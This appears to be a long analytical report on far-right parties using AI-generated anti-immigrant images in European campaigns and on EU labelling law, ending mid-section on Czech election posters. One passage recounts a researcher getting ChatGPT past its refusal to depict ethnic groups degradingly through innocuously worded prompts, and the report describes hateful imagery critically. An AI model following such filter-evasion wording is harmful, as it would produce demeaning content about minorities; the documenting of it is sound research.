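One of the signatories was Identity and Democracy, the alliance of far-right parties that included the National Rally and Italy's League. DFRLab found that the alliance had used Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in dozens of cases since at least autumn 2023. The pictures showed migrants supposedly invading the EU, tractors at farmers' protests, and EU politicians in an unflattering light. Only one carried a label, and DFRLab concluded that nearly all the posts broke the code.

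Some of the evidence for this is weak because it predates, or may predate, the promise. The best-documented example is a video that the alliance's French Facebook page ran as a paid advertisement. It claimed that Europe faced an alarming migration crisis, combined nine AI-generated images of migrants, EU institutions, protests and explosions, and reached 29,406 people on Facebook and Instagram. But it first appeared on 20 October, and DFRLab published its findings in June 2024, so the video dates from October 2023 at the latest, about half a year before the signing. The alliance's French website also used AI images of migrants on at least three posters urging members of the European Parliament not to vote for the EU's migration pact. Parliament voted on the pact on 10 April 2024, one day after the signing, so these posters may also predate the promise.

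The National Rally's pictures from May and June are a clearer breach, because the party posted them after its alliance had signed the code. The breach was still indirect, since the code bound only European parties and any national members that signed up to it. According to Desmarais, no French national party did, so Reconquête, which had 33 unlabelled posts, had made no commitment under the code.

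Nobody could enforce the code in any case, because it is voluntary by its own terms and provides no penalty. Nazari and De Sessa (2024), in *Salvini and Lega’s electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images*, measured the League's posts against the same clause and also describe the agreement as non-binding.

### The municipal elections of 2026

AI Forensics repeated its audit for the municipal elections, collecting posts from 14 January to 14 March 2026, the day before the first round. It covered only parties competing in these elections, and only their posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It left out LinkedIn and the parties' websites, which probably matters little because it had found no AI pictures there in 2024.

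According to AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), using AI had become normal, and AI images were increasingly replacing campaign material made by people. Some parties had also moved from photorealistic images towards cartoonish ones, including in anti-immigrant messages. Most of the AI content still had no label, even where the file contained a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, that would have let software identify the image as AI-generated without guesswork.

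AI Forensics found the heaviest use "on the right and far right, particularly Renaissance and Reconquête", plus one case from the Communist Party. Renaissance is Macron's party, which most people would place in the centre, and the 2024 audit had found no AI pictures on its accounts. Its inclusion suggests that the use of these tools in France isn't limited to the far right. The organisation's summary doesn't link the anti-immigrant pictures to particular parties, so it doesn't show that Renaissance attacked migrants.

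A research brief on the same elections, *L’IA dans les élections municipales 2026*, counts AI posters and chatbots that answer questions about a party's programme as legitimate uses of AI, and lists defamatory deepfakes, misleading images and fake grassroots campaigns as confirmed abuses. An audit of AI use would count both a poster of an invented Parisian on a bicycle and a poster of invented migrants at the border, but only the second raises the question of how a campaign treats a minority.

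Labels were also missing in the Netherlands. The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) covered posts on four platforms by parties and candidates in 30 municipalities, by national party accounts and by some influencers. In these posts, 90% of the AI-generated content, on subjects from immigration to the candidates themselves, had no disclosure.

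### Who has to label what

The EU now has three laws that bear on such pictures, and each places its duties on different people.

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections. One measure it lists is marking realistic fakes prominently. In spring 2024 the European Commission added election guidelines, which recommend that platforms label AI pictures that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for genuine. A platform can choose other measures if it can show that they work, though Romano and colleagues treat labelling as a strict requirement that the platforms broke. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, questioned how well the rules on AI in elections worked in practice and pointed to the Commission's investigations of Meta and Microsoft.

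Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of image generators to put a machine-readable mark in every picture their systems generate, with an exception for tools that only help with ordinary editing. People and organisations that use a generator must visibly disclose deep fakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call these users "deployers", a group that includes political parties but not people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

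Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to give image generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the marks, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. That extension has now ended. The regulation did not postpone the duty to label deep fakes.

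According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Content made public before the duties began does not need a label, so none of the posts in either French audit needs one.

The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, deals with money and targeting. A political advertisement must carry a notice that identifies it as one and names the sponsor, the sum paid and the election it concerns. The regulation does not separately require disclosure that an image was made with AI. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, so Identity and Democracy could no longer pay to promote its migration video on Facebook, though it could still post the video for free.

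### The boats on the beach

The picture of people approaching a beach in boats is a good test of these rules. Suppose a French party generates it today and posts it on X, once in a photographic style and once as a cartoon.

| Rule | Who must act | Photographic version | Cartoon version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct of 2024 | Parties that signed, for that election only | Label | Label, on the broad reading |
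| Digital Services Act and election guidelines | Very large platforms | Label recommended | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, duty to mark | Maker of the image generator | Hidden mark | Hidden mark |
| AI Act, duty to disclose | Party or agency that used the generator | Visible label | Probably none |
| Regulation on political advertising | Sponsor, advertising firms and publisher | Notice, if it is an advertisement | Notice, if it is an advertisement |

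The two versions differ because of how the AI Act defines a deep fake. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* lists four conditions from the Commission's guidelines that a picture must meet to count as one. It must show a person, object, place, entity or event, that subject must exist or be able to exist, the picture must noticeably resemble it, and the party's expected audience must be liable to take the picture for authentic. Boats full of migrants do land on beaches, so both versions could meet the first three conditions, but only the photographic one is likely to meet the fourth.

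It makes no difference whether the party meant to deceive anyone, as the law firm Covington noted when the guidelines were still a draft. The party also can't rely on the hidden mark, because viewers must be able to see the label without special tools from the moment they first encounter the picture, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The Commission has proposed icons for this purpose, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission has also approved a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply.

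A party could argue that its poster is satire. Under the Act, evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. An angry poster with a slogan about immigration would have some difficulty qualifying, though a caricature of Macron in a rowing boat might not need the exception, because nobody would think it real.

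Parties can also probably avoid the duty by reposting supporters' pictures, as Les Patriotes did before the duty existed. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who only passes on AI content and had no authority over how the generator was used is not a deployer. The supporter who made the picture may be exempt as a private person. A client who orders a poster from an advertising agency is not a deployer either if it takes no part in deciding whether and how the agency uses AI. The agency then has to label a deep fake. Platforms that only host the picture have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

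Even if the maker of an image generator puts a perfect watermark in a picture, a reader on X may never be told about it. The Digital Services Act is the best chance of closing this gap, since the largest platforms have the necessary software and face possible fines. The 2026 audit suggests that they had not closed it by March, though makers weren't yet required to mark anything then. The maker of an open-weight model must build in the marking, but a user with some skill who runs the model at home can remove it.

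The labelling rules have the least effect on cartoons. If parties keep moving towards stylised pictures, a trend AI Forensics observed, a growing share of the hostile ones will need no visible label. This is consistent with the law's purpose. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 aims to reduce deception, impersonation, manipulation and fraud, and viewers would not mistake a cartoon of an endless fleet for a photograph.

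A label also wouldn't change much about the photographic version. Viewers would learn that the boats pictured never landed, but not how many people arrived that year, why they left home, or that most immigrants don't come by boat. A label may affect viewers' trust, which experiments can measure, but it leaves the claim about migrants in place, and a party that labels the picture has met its obligations under Article 50.

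In autumn 2026, Julien Odoul posted a photograph of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab. If he used AI, the new labelling duty would have applied. A label would have corrected the false impression that she had gone out with her hair uncovered, but it would not have restored her choice of how to appear in public.

Beyond labelling rules, French judges can annul an election when a fake affects the vote. On 4 December 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled the municipal election in Vars, in the Alps. *La justice annule les municipales de Vars après un deepfake* (Loupia, 2026) reports that voters had received an AI-made video ridiculing the outgoing mayor, Dominique Laudré, by text message and WhatsApp until election day, and that the rival list had won by six votes. A candidate who loses so narrowly has a clear grievance to take to court, but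 the AI-generated images of people in boats show no real person who could bring a case.

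## Italy: the League's pictures of crime suspects

In spring 2025, Italy's League used AI-made pictures of migrants to illustrate crime reports, whereas most such pictures in the French and German campaigns illustrated a slogan. The League, led by Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini, belongs to Giorgia Meloni's governing coalition. Within about a month, the party posted dozens of apparently AI-generated pictures on Facebook, Instagram and X, according to Arab News' *Italy’s far-right League faces complaint over ‘racist, Islamophobic’ AI-generated images* (2025). Many of them show men of colour, often armed with knives, attacking women or police officers.

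The pictures appeared with headlines about particular cases. One post, with the words "Islam says so", was about an Iranian who had abused his wife and beaten his son. Another was about a victim in Reggio Emilia who had been beaten to make her wear the veil and give up school and friends. At least one post had nothing to do with crime and attacked the EU for spending ten million euros on a "European Quran", which is in fact a research project on the book's influence in Europe between the 12th and 19th centuries.

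### How such a post works

One of the posts cites an article in the newspaper *Il Giorno*. The post's picture shows a mother and father in Islamic dress who appear to be shouting at a young girl.

The post starts from a real story, so a sceptical reader who looks for the article will find it and may then trust the rest of the post. Sessa (2025), in a factsheet for the research group EU DisinfoLab, describes this mixture of fact and exaggeration as typical of Italian disinformation. Crime stories are especially useful for such disinformation, and EDMO's *Weekly Pulse 21 May* (2026) lists them among the material on which far-right accounts and clickbait pages thrive.

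The picture adds details that aren't in the story. *Il Giorno* published no photographs of the family and didn't mention its religion. The only related detail it reported was that the girl had attended Arabic classes. If the League had written that the parents were devout Muslims, a fact-checker could have quoted the sentence and pointed out that the article doesn't support it. The clothes in the picture imply the same thing, but there is no sentence to quote. Nobody outside the League knows whether the prompt asked for Islamic dress or the image generator added it by default, as generators often do for people from the Middle East.

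Many of the posts show pixelated faces, which imply that there is a real person who needs protection. As EDMO points out, this makes the League's pictures look more credible. The pixelation may also hide the flaws around eyes and mouths that reveal many pictures as AI-generated.

Finally, the reader draws a conclusion about a group. Each post is about one family or one attacker, but people who follow the League's accounts see the same kind of man again and again. Sometimes the conclusion is in the headline. The words "Islam says so" in one headline are apparently the Iranian man's own excuse, so the League could publish a claim about a whole religion as a quotation from a man accused of violence.

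### The complaint and the League's reply

On 17 April 2025 the centre-left Democratic Party and the Greens and Left Alliance complained to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. Antonio Nicita, a Democratic senator, said the pictures contained "almost all categories of hate speech", including racism, xenophobia and Islamophobia. He accused the League of using AI to portray immigrants and Arabs as potential criminals, thieves and rapists. Emilio Borrelli, a Greens and Left Alliance MP, said the aim was to frighten people and incite hatred.

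Nicita also said that blurring the supposed victims' faces was deceptive because it led users to believe the pictures were real.

A League spokesperson confirmed that some of the pictures were digitally generated. "The point is not the image. The point is the fact," the spokesperson said, adding that the posts relied on true reports from Italian newspapers. Asked whether the party knew that the pictures could incite hatred, the spokesperson replied that the party's solidarity was with the victims and that critics were using the word "xenophobia" to censor debate.

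Part of this reply is hard to dispute, because crimes committed by foreigners are a legitimate subject for a party and newspapers had already reported these cases. In the Reggio Emilia post, the veil is part of the reported crime, so showing it adds nothing false. Critics who object only that such a picture is unpleasant are asking the League not to talk about the case.

The reply doesn't defend the *Il Giorno* post, because the unsupported detail is in the picture, not in the reported facts. It is also hard to believe the image was irrelevant, since the League could have used a photograph of a police car, as newspapers often do, or no picture at all.

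The posts as a whole can be unfair even if each report is accurate, because they depend on which crimes newspapers cover and which of those the League picks. Carta di Roma's *Notizie senza volto* (2025), a report on how Italian media cover migration, found an alarmist tone in 11.2 per cent of newspaper headlines. But only 7 per cent of television news reports included the words of migrants or refugees, and crime coverage from Milan and Rome tended to conflate migration with deviance. A party that takes only the crimes by foreigners from this coverage makes the picture even more one-sided.

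### What AGCOM and the platforms did

By early December 2026, more than a year and a half after the complaint, there was no public record of an AGCOM decision on it or of Facebook, Instagram or X removing any of the pictures. The lack of a published decision doesn't mean that AGCOM found the pictures lawful.

AGCOM, the Italian authority responsible for the EU's Digital Services Act, may have had less power than the press coverage suggested. Arab News wrote that under the Act it could order the removal of posts, shut down accounts or fine platforms. But the Act leaves supervising a platform mainly to the country where it has its EU headquarters, which is Ireland for Facebook, Instagram and X, and to the European Commission for the largest platforms. AGCOM could ask the Irish authorities or the Commission to act, but could hardly have fined Meta on its own over these posts.

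*Rapporto del Comitato sull’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), written by a committee of experts that advises the regulator AGCOM, describes AGCOM's authority over AI-made content as indirect. AGCOM does not supervise AI as such, but it can step in when people use AI to spread illegal content, including hate speech, on platforms within its remit. The committee considers the penalties in AGCOM's founding law of 1997 too small to deter large platforms. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but these fall on the platform, not on the party that posted the picture.

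AGCOM also had little recent experience in this field. Sessa notes that AGCOM set up a disinformation observatory during the pandemic and archived it after years without updates.

The platforms could have labelled the pictures without waiting for a regulator. Forensic experts found clear signs of AI in all the images, but the platforms' automatic tools had failed to label most of them. A year earlier, Meta had not labelled Salvini's AI images either, despite promising to label such images, according to The Daily Dot's *Days before EU elections, Facebook is failing to flag inflammatory AI ads*.

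### The European campaign of 2024

That earlier set of pictures belonged to the League's European election campaign, whose slogan was "More Italy, less Europe". Nazari and De Sessa counted 19 posts with unmarked AI images on the accounts of Salvini and the party between 22 May and 9 June 2024, although their breakdown by account adds up to 18. Most of these posts were not about migrants. Nazari and De Sessa list links by theme: six posts on Italian food and farming, five on the supposed replacement of Europeans by Muslims, three on the traditional family, three on the war in Ukraine and two on how the EU is run.

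One post about Muslims shows bearded men in traditional Arab clothing burning a copy of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The caption rejects "obscurantist and violent 'cultures'" that it describes as invading Europe. A second picture, which DFRLab also found, shows children in hijabs with school backpacks. Both refer to a case in which a middle school teacher reportedly excused some Muslim pupils from studying Dante. Salvini claimed that the pupils had refused to study him.

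This picture is much further from its source than the one of the shouting parents. It turns schoolchildren who skip a lesson into grown men who burn a book, and a teacher's decision into an attack on Italian culture. The League could still reply that the post is based on a true report, but that does little to show that the picture is accurate.

The League does not appear to have paid to promote the burning of Dante. Nazari and De Sessa found only one Facebook advertisement with an AI image, which cost between €4,500 and €5,000 and reached more than 3 million users. The image was probably one that The Daily Dot reports as a paid advertisement. It shows a pregnant, bearded man who resembles Jesus next to a happy heterosexual couple with children. It mocked trans people and same-sex parents, but it also offended Catholics, who make up much of the League's support, and progressives shared it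 as an alternative nativity scene.

The post had 612,000 views on X. The Daily Dot counted more than 22,000 comments on Instagram, mostly negative, so the post's wide reach was partly due to people who disliked it. These figures are rough, as Nazari and De Sessa recorded only 13,400 comments on all the Instagram posts in their collection. One expert dismissed the AI pictures as "botched work", possibly by a junior member of staff.

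Few rules applied to the campaign. The EU-wide code of conduct, in which signatories promised labels, did not bind the League because only its European alliance had signed it. Italy's campaign law, which the campaign adviser Dino Amenduni described to The Daily Dot as "stuck in the 80s", does not account for social media.

The 2024 pictures looked like campaign posters, and their slogan showed who had made them. The 2025 pictures looked more like news items, with a headline, a newspaper's name and a blurred face.

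### Deceiving readers and generalising about a group

The complaint to AGCOM combined two accusations, deception and hatred, but a post can involve either one alone. If the League had published only genuine police photographs of foreign suspects, with accurate captions, it would not have deceived anyone about any case. But dozens of such posts, with no Italian suspects among them, would still suggest that foreigners are violent. A pixelated, AI-made picture of a white Italian burglar, presented as a news photograph, would deceive readers without attacking a minority.

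The League's pictures both deceive and generalise, and the deception strengthens the generalisation. A photographer has to show the suspect as he is, but a party using an image generator can choose the features by which readers will recognise the group, such as a beard or a headscarf. A picture of one man with a knife is not dehumanising in itself, since some men do attack people with knives, but many pictures in which dark-skinned men do nothing but attack people come close to showing a group as violent by nature.

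Illustrating a true story with invented people isn't always wrong. Television programmes reconstruct crimes with actors, and newspapers print drawings of scenes that nobody photographed. These practices are honest when viewers know what they are looking at and the picture keeps to the known facts. The League's pictures had no labels, and at least the *Il Giorno* picture also went beyond the facts. A label would have fixed only the first problem, because readers might still have assumed that the parents' clothes were based on the article.

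The AI Act's labelling duty now covers part of this deception, but it took effect after the League had published its pictures. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. The law sets a prison term of one to five years for illegally distributing AI-generated or manipulated content that causes harm, according to EBU Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* (2026). An invented attacker cannot suffer harm, but the family in the *Il Giorno* story is real. If neighbours could identify them from the article, the parents might argue that the picture misrepresented them. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, since the picture doesn't reproduce anyone's face.

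In January 2025, three months before the complaint, Democratic Party members of parliament proposed a bill against deceptive AI content in election and referendum campaigns, *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212* (Ascani, Braga and colleagues, 2025). According to a committee opinion published by the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house, the bill includes bans, compulsory labels and powers for AGCOM to stop and block such content. This would give the regulator a much more direct role than it has under the Digital Services Act. The bill would cover the League's crime posts only if they counted as campaigning. Italy held a referendum on easier access to citizenship in June 2025, but a post about a knife attack need not mention it.

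A bill from Noi Moderati (2025), a small party in Meloni's coalition, would require anyone who makes or spreads a deepfake, in a campaign or not, to label it visibly. But it defines a deepfake as resembling "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events. The attackers in the League's images are invented, so the images would need a label only if the scene resembled the real crime closely enough. A later Democratic Party bill, *Disposizioni per la tutela dell’identità personale* (Ascani, Schlein and colleagues), would protect personal identity, which an invented attacker doesn't have.

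Generalising about a group is mainly a matter for criminal law. Article 604-bis of the Italian penal code punishes propaganda based on racial or ethnic hatred, and incitement to discrimination or violence on racial, ethnic, national or religious grounds. A single post about a real crime would be a weak case. Prosecutors would have to rely on the series as a whole, or on headlines that blame a religion, and show that the League was stirring up hatred rather than criticising immigration policy. The EU's regulation on political advertising doesn't solve this problem because, as AGCOM's experts point out, it requires transparency but does not forbid emotional manipulation.

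There is a good reason not to close this gap with a general ban on one-sided pictures of a group. Politicians constantly generalise about bankers, landlords and civil servants, and the regulator would have to decide which selection of accurate crime reports is fair. It would also have to apply the ban to parties outside the far right. Sessa found that Meloni's government misled the public by exaggerating what its migrant centres in Albania had achieved, and that the opposition did so by inflating their cost to almost a billion euros.

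## Videos of European cities changed by immigration

The League defended its pictures of crime suspects by citing the newspaper reports they were based on. That same spring Silvia Sardone, a League member of the European Parliament, posted a Facebook video of "Milan in 2050", which was not based on any news report. It shows Islamic flags, churches turned into mosques, dirty and crowded streets, and squares turned into chaotic markets. Her caption asked, "Do we really want this future for Milan and the European capitals?"

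Sardone wrote that she was reposting the video, which was circulating online. EDMO traces it to a TikTok trend of clips that imagined European capitals at a particular time. The trend later became racist.

### From a TikTok trend to politicians

In early 2025, TikTok users posted thousands of AI-generated clips that put the viewer in the place of someone in another era, usually opening with "POV: You wake up" (POV means point of view). *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (Brolich and Neovesky, 2026) found 5,565 such clips in English with a link to history, posted by 2,023 creators and viewed 765 million times in total. Most were about wars, disasters and other dramatic events, such as the Black Death, though a few were set in the future. Uploads peaked in February and March, shortly before Sardone's post.

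Brolich and Neovesky didn't study anti-immigrant versions, but their figures may help explain why the format appealed to people without a following. Half of the clips got 876 views or fewer, while the most successful got more than 67 million. Well-known creators said they spent four to eight hours on a clip, using ChatGPT for research and other AI tools to make and animate the pictures. A creator can turn such a clip into one about immigration by changing little more than the date and the street.

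Anonymous accounts have posted AI-generated videos of European cities changed by immigration. "London in 2050" shows Big Ben smouldering above piles of rubbish and crowds in Islamic dress, with Arabic-looking graffiti on its walls. The British far-right activist Tommy Robinson reposted it on X in June 2025 and got more than half a million views, according to Malpas's AFP report *AI tools ‘exploited’ for racist European city videos*. The Austrian radical nationalist Martin Sellner and the Belgian member of parliament Sam van Rooy also reposted such clips. Wilders' party released its own video, "Netherlands in 2050", showing women in headscarves, for the Dutch election that October.

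TikTok banned the account behind Robinson's clips but could not remove the copies on X and Facebook. According to *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), TikTok can also keep a video out of its main recommendation feed for "indirectly" demeaning a protected group, and it counts immigration status as a protected attribute, which the six image companies do not.

People who share these clips often suggest that AI is objectively predicting the future. AFP tested this by asking ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Google's video generator Veo 3 to show London and other cities in 2050, and the depictions were generally positive. The decay in the far-right clips therefore probably came from the people who wrote the prompts.

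Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University's campus in Qatar, showed Malpas how such a prompt can get past a filter. ChatGPT refused to draw ethnic groups in degrading ways, but it drew "a bleak, diverse, survivalist London" and then made it "more inclusive, with mosques too". The final picture shows ragged, bearded men rowing on a Thames full of rubbish, below a skyline of mosques. Neither request contains a hateful word, so a filter that looks for such words would find nothing.

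### The "great replacement"

Beatriz Lopes Buarque, a researcher at the London School of Economics, told AFP that the clips are a "visual representation of the great replacement conspiracy theory". The French writer Renaud Camus popularised this theory, which claims that Western elites are deliberately replacing the native population with immigrants. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called his manifesto "The Great Replacement". Buarque said that round dates such as 2050 appear in the related "white genocide" theory, which has antisemitic elements.

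The theory attributes a measurable change in population to a secret plan, for which there is no evidence. Sardone's video shows only the supposed outcome. Viewers who know the theory can infer who is supposedly to blame, while others may see a warning about lax immigration policy. The video illustrates the theory well, but sharing it doesn't prove that someone believes in the plan.

The video also equates a larger Muslim population with Muslim rule. Immigration could increase the number of Muslims in Milan, but churches would become mosques only if their owners gave them up, and flags would cover the monuments only if the city allowed it. The dirt is a separate insult, because a city's religious makeup doesn't determine how often it collects rubbish.

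Wilders has made the more precise forecast that Islam will be the largest religion in the Netherlands by 2050. About 6 per cent of the population now identify as Muslim. Most Dutch people have no religion, so if the churches kept shrinking, Islam could become the largest religion while Muslims remained a small minority. Even if Wilders is right, the country might look nothing like these videos.

### Why a forecast is hard to check

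An earlier video, by the Polish right-wing politician Dariusz Matecki, set a much closer date. In July 2023 he used AI-generated images to depict Poland if the centrist Donald Tusk came to power in that October's election. They showed illegal immigrants breaking into the country and transgender teachers with grotesquely exaggerated features in its schools. Tusk did become prime minister, so Poles could check the prediction. In 2025 his government suspended the right to claim asylum at the border with Belarus, a policy at odds with what Matecki had predicted. Nobody can check a prediction set 25 years ahead before the next few elections.

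The Irish People, a new far-right party in Ireland, instead used AI-generated pictures of local people to contrast a "pure" Ireland of earlier times with a catastrophic present, much as the AfD does for Germany with its blond families. A generated picture of happy villagers is hard to rebut with historical facts because it doesn't show a particular year. If a historian pointed out that hundreds of thousands of people left Ireland in the 1950s, mostly to find work, the party could say it meant another period.

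Altered photographs of Budapest spread on Facebook and X after Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026. Orbán had opposed migration into the EU throughout his 16 years in power. One image shows the Fisherman's Bastion, a landmark above the Danube, covered in graffiti, with street vendors of African appearance in front of it. *Synthetic images of migrants in European capital stoke division online* (Lee, 2026), a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, traced it to an unaltered photograph on UNESCO's website from April 2025. Another image shows the Great Market Hall with heaps of rubbish, a kebab stall, and Muslim men and women in traditional dress. It was made from a photograph on Wikipedia and carried a "Made with AI" label.

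AAP rated as false the claim that the pictures show migrants at run-down sites in Budapest, a useful correction for anyone who took them for photographs. However, the caption on the second picture was a sarcastic prediction: "Hungary has voted for change. Budapest will finally look like a modern European city." Its writer could accept the whole fact-check and still stand by that prediction.

After the right won Spain's election of 29 November 2026, a video showed the Puerta del Sol, the square at the centre of Madrid, changing overnight from a camp of immigrants in tents to a clean and tidy place. Text at the top falsely claimed that Spain had chosen a new president and removed its immigrants overnight, and the words "@byfake" appeared at the bottom. One Instagram account's copy had 5.5 million views and 291,000 shares within a day, as Erfurth (2026) reported in *Video sætter nettet i brand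 efter Spaniens valg* for the Danish newspaper B.T.

Erfurth concludes from the comments that many viewers had missed this notice. Some probably had, but comments such as "The world is healing", which got more than 1,000 likes, could also come from people who knew the scene was invented and liked the idea. Such people would not need a correction. The sociologist Nadiya N. Ali makes a similar point about the limits of fact-checking in *How AI resurrects racist stereotypes and disinformation*, and adds that stories that play on deep fears spread around the world before fact-checkers can flag them.

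The usual ways of assessing harm also work poorly for these clips. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 items checked by the charity Full Fact that were, or may have been, made with AI. They judged that 46 could contribute to real harm and that 66 had little or no potential to do so, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. Belief is a sensible test for a fake announcement by a prime minister, but less so for "London in 2050", whose effect doesn't depend on anyone mistaking it for a record of events. Such clips are also probably rare in a sample of fact-checks, since fact-checkers prefer claims they can check.

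Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues accept that seeing similar claims repeatedly may have a cumulative effect. Claes de Vreese, a professor of political communication, told B.T. that a single AI video doesn't change voters' minds, but that a flood of material can make a subject such as immigration seem more important than it is.

### Who makes the clips and what they earn

Journalists and researchers have identified several producers since 2025. Most of their findings are about anti-immigrant AI content in general, which includes the clips of ruined cities.

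| Producer | Based in | Reach | Known income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of "London in 2050" | Unknown | Over 500,000 views for Robinson's repost | Fees for courses, amount unknown |
| Network linked to Geeth Sooriyapura | Sri Lanka | 1.6 million followers and group members on Facebook | $300,000, by his own account |
| "Britain Today" | Pakistan | 192,000 followers on Facebook | About $1,500 a month from that page, by the owner's account |
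| TikTok accounts with shops | Mostly unknown | Nearly 4 million views for the most popular video | Commission, usually up to 20 per cent of each sale |
| The Node Project | Britain | One million followers on Instagram | £4,000 from a political party, among other income |

The maker of "London in 2050" uses a pseudonym, sells courses on making such clips, and recommends conspiracy theories as a "great" topic for attracting clicks. Producers of similar videos hide their locations but appear to live in Greece, Britain and elsewhere.

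The Sri Lankan network is the largest that investigators have described. According to ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), it consisted of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups. One of its images, presented as Britain's future, shows leering dark-skinned Muslim men around a blue-eyed white woman on a bus. Its most popular AI-generated picture, of soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, got 123,000 likes. The network's ten most-viewed posts, not all of them AI-generated, got 45 million views in total. The top one showed a real rally.

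The motive seems to have been money. Some of the pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, and one had belonged to a Mexican church before it switched to AI-generated attacks on migrants. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes Sooriyapura as saying he aimed at "old people", because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports his claim to have earned $300,000. He teaches others how to make money on Facebook, which gives him a reason to exaggerate the figure.

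The owner of "Britain Today" is a devout Muslim, but his pages called for the deportation of all Muslims from Britain and spread the "great replacement" theory, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) ("slop" is mass-produced AI content). A tutorial he had learned from shows how little work the videos take. The user asks Gemini for a summary of trending news, pastes it into the video editor CapCut to generate a video, and has ChatGPT make the thumbnail. Facebook pays according to how well the posts do.

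He told the Bureau that his English was too poor to understand the posts. The journalists doubted this, because many of the visual clues can be understood without English. One video showed the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress. Meta deleted the accounts after the Bureau reported them. Meta's rules already allowed it to cut payments for inflammatory posts about immigration, but ISD found that it enforced these rules poorly. ISD also found no AI labels on the Sri Lankan network's lifelike images.

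The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found eleven accounts that posted racist AI videos and also ran shops offering goods such as instant noodles and phone accessories. In the most popular video, a white man with a megaphone tells South Asian people in a small boat that they may land only if they promise to wear deodorant. TikTok removed 23 videos after the Bureau's enquiry and said three of the accounts had made sales.

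Politicians get material from these producers, sometimes for free. Two politicians from Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration, shared posts from the Sri Lankan network. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) revealed that the far-right party Advance UK commissioned its main video for the 2026 Gorton and Denton by-election from the Node Project, the group behind the invented rapper Danny Bones. The fee was £4,000, according to Ette Media's *Borders are opening, prices are soaring*. In one of his videos, Bones wears black military gear marked "Mass Deportation Unit". Novara Media's *Revealed* identified the Node Project's founders as Denver Bamber, a music producer who had built his career with mostly Black British rappers, and Theo Blackledge, an animator.

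Generated clips also compete with real footage. In *Social media*, written for DW, Primavera (2026) describes "decline porn": videos of drug use, crime and rubbish in European cities, which their makers often blame on migration. London's universities say that viral claims about the city's dangers put off prospective students, according to Times Higher Education's *Viral disinformation about London safety ‘damaging universities’* (2026).

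### Political imagination and satire

A politician can defend a video like Sardone's as a way of imagining the future. Politics is largely an argument about what will happen if voters choose one party over another, and exaggeration is normal. Climate campaigners, for example, publish pictures of London under water. In Michel Houellebecq's novel *Submission* (2015), an Islamic party takes power in France, and few people would want a court to judge whether his forecast was reasonable.

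This is a good reason not to ban such videos, but it doesn't answer the objection to how they show Muslims. A picture of a flooded city doesn't present any ethnic or religious group as the problem, but the clips of Milan and London do. They show the residents as a crowd in Islamic dress among the rubbish, which comes close to dehumanisation. Those residents are not wholly imaginary, since a Muslim child born in Milan in 2025 will be 25 in 2050.

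Satire is a weaker defence. Sardone asked her question in earnest, and some admirers treat the clips as a kind of reporting. *Eurabia*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, takes its title from an older conspiracy theory about Europe's surrender to the Arab world. It praises an AI video of Paris in which a flag with the words "Purity through Obedience" hangs on Notre-Dame and drones enforce sharia, the Islamic legal code. It suggests that a future historian might include the video in a chronicle of Europe's last days. The commercial producers can't easily claim either defence, as the owner of "Britain Today" said he hadn't even looked at the content of his posts, but their indifference doesn't make a politician who shares such a clip any less sincere.

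The EU's labelling duty hardly affects the 2050 clips, because viewers know that nobody has filmed that year. But the Madrid video shows a real square in the present, in a realistic style, so its maker would probably have to label it if the Act applies to them. The small "@byfake", which many viewers overlooked, is unlikely to be enough.

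## The Czech election posters tried as incitement to hatred

In June 2026 a Czech court convicted the governing party Freedom and Direct Democracy (SPD) of incitement to hatred over two election posters with AI-generated pictures. A higher court acquitted it three months later. Tomio Okamura founded and leads the far-right party. Most makers of the "2050" clips are anonymous, but SPD was a known organisation that could be tried and fined.

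### The two posters

One poster shows a dark-skinned man in a bloodstained shirt, holding a bloody knife. According to Brno Daily's *Court Imposes CZK 3 Million Fine On SPD For Election Posters*, its slogan is that imported "surgeons" won't cure the problems of the health service, and a second line calls for a halt to the EU's migration pact, a set of asylum laws from 2024. The word "surgeons" mocks the argument that immigrants can fill gaps in hospitals, implying that they attack people with knives.

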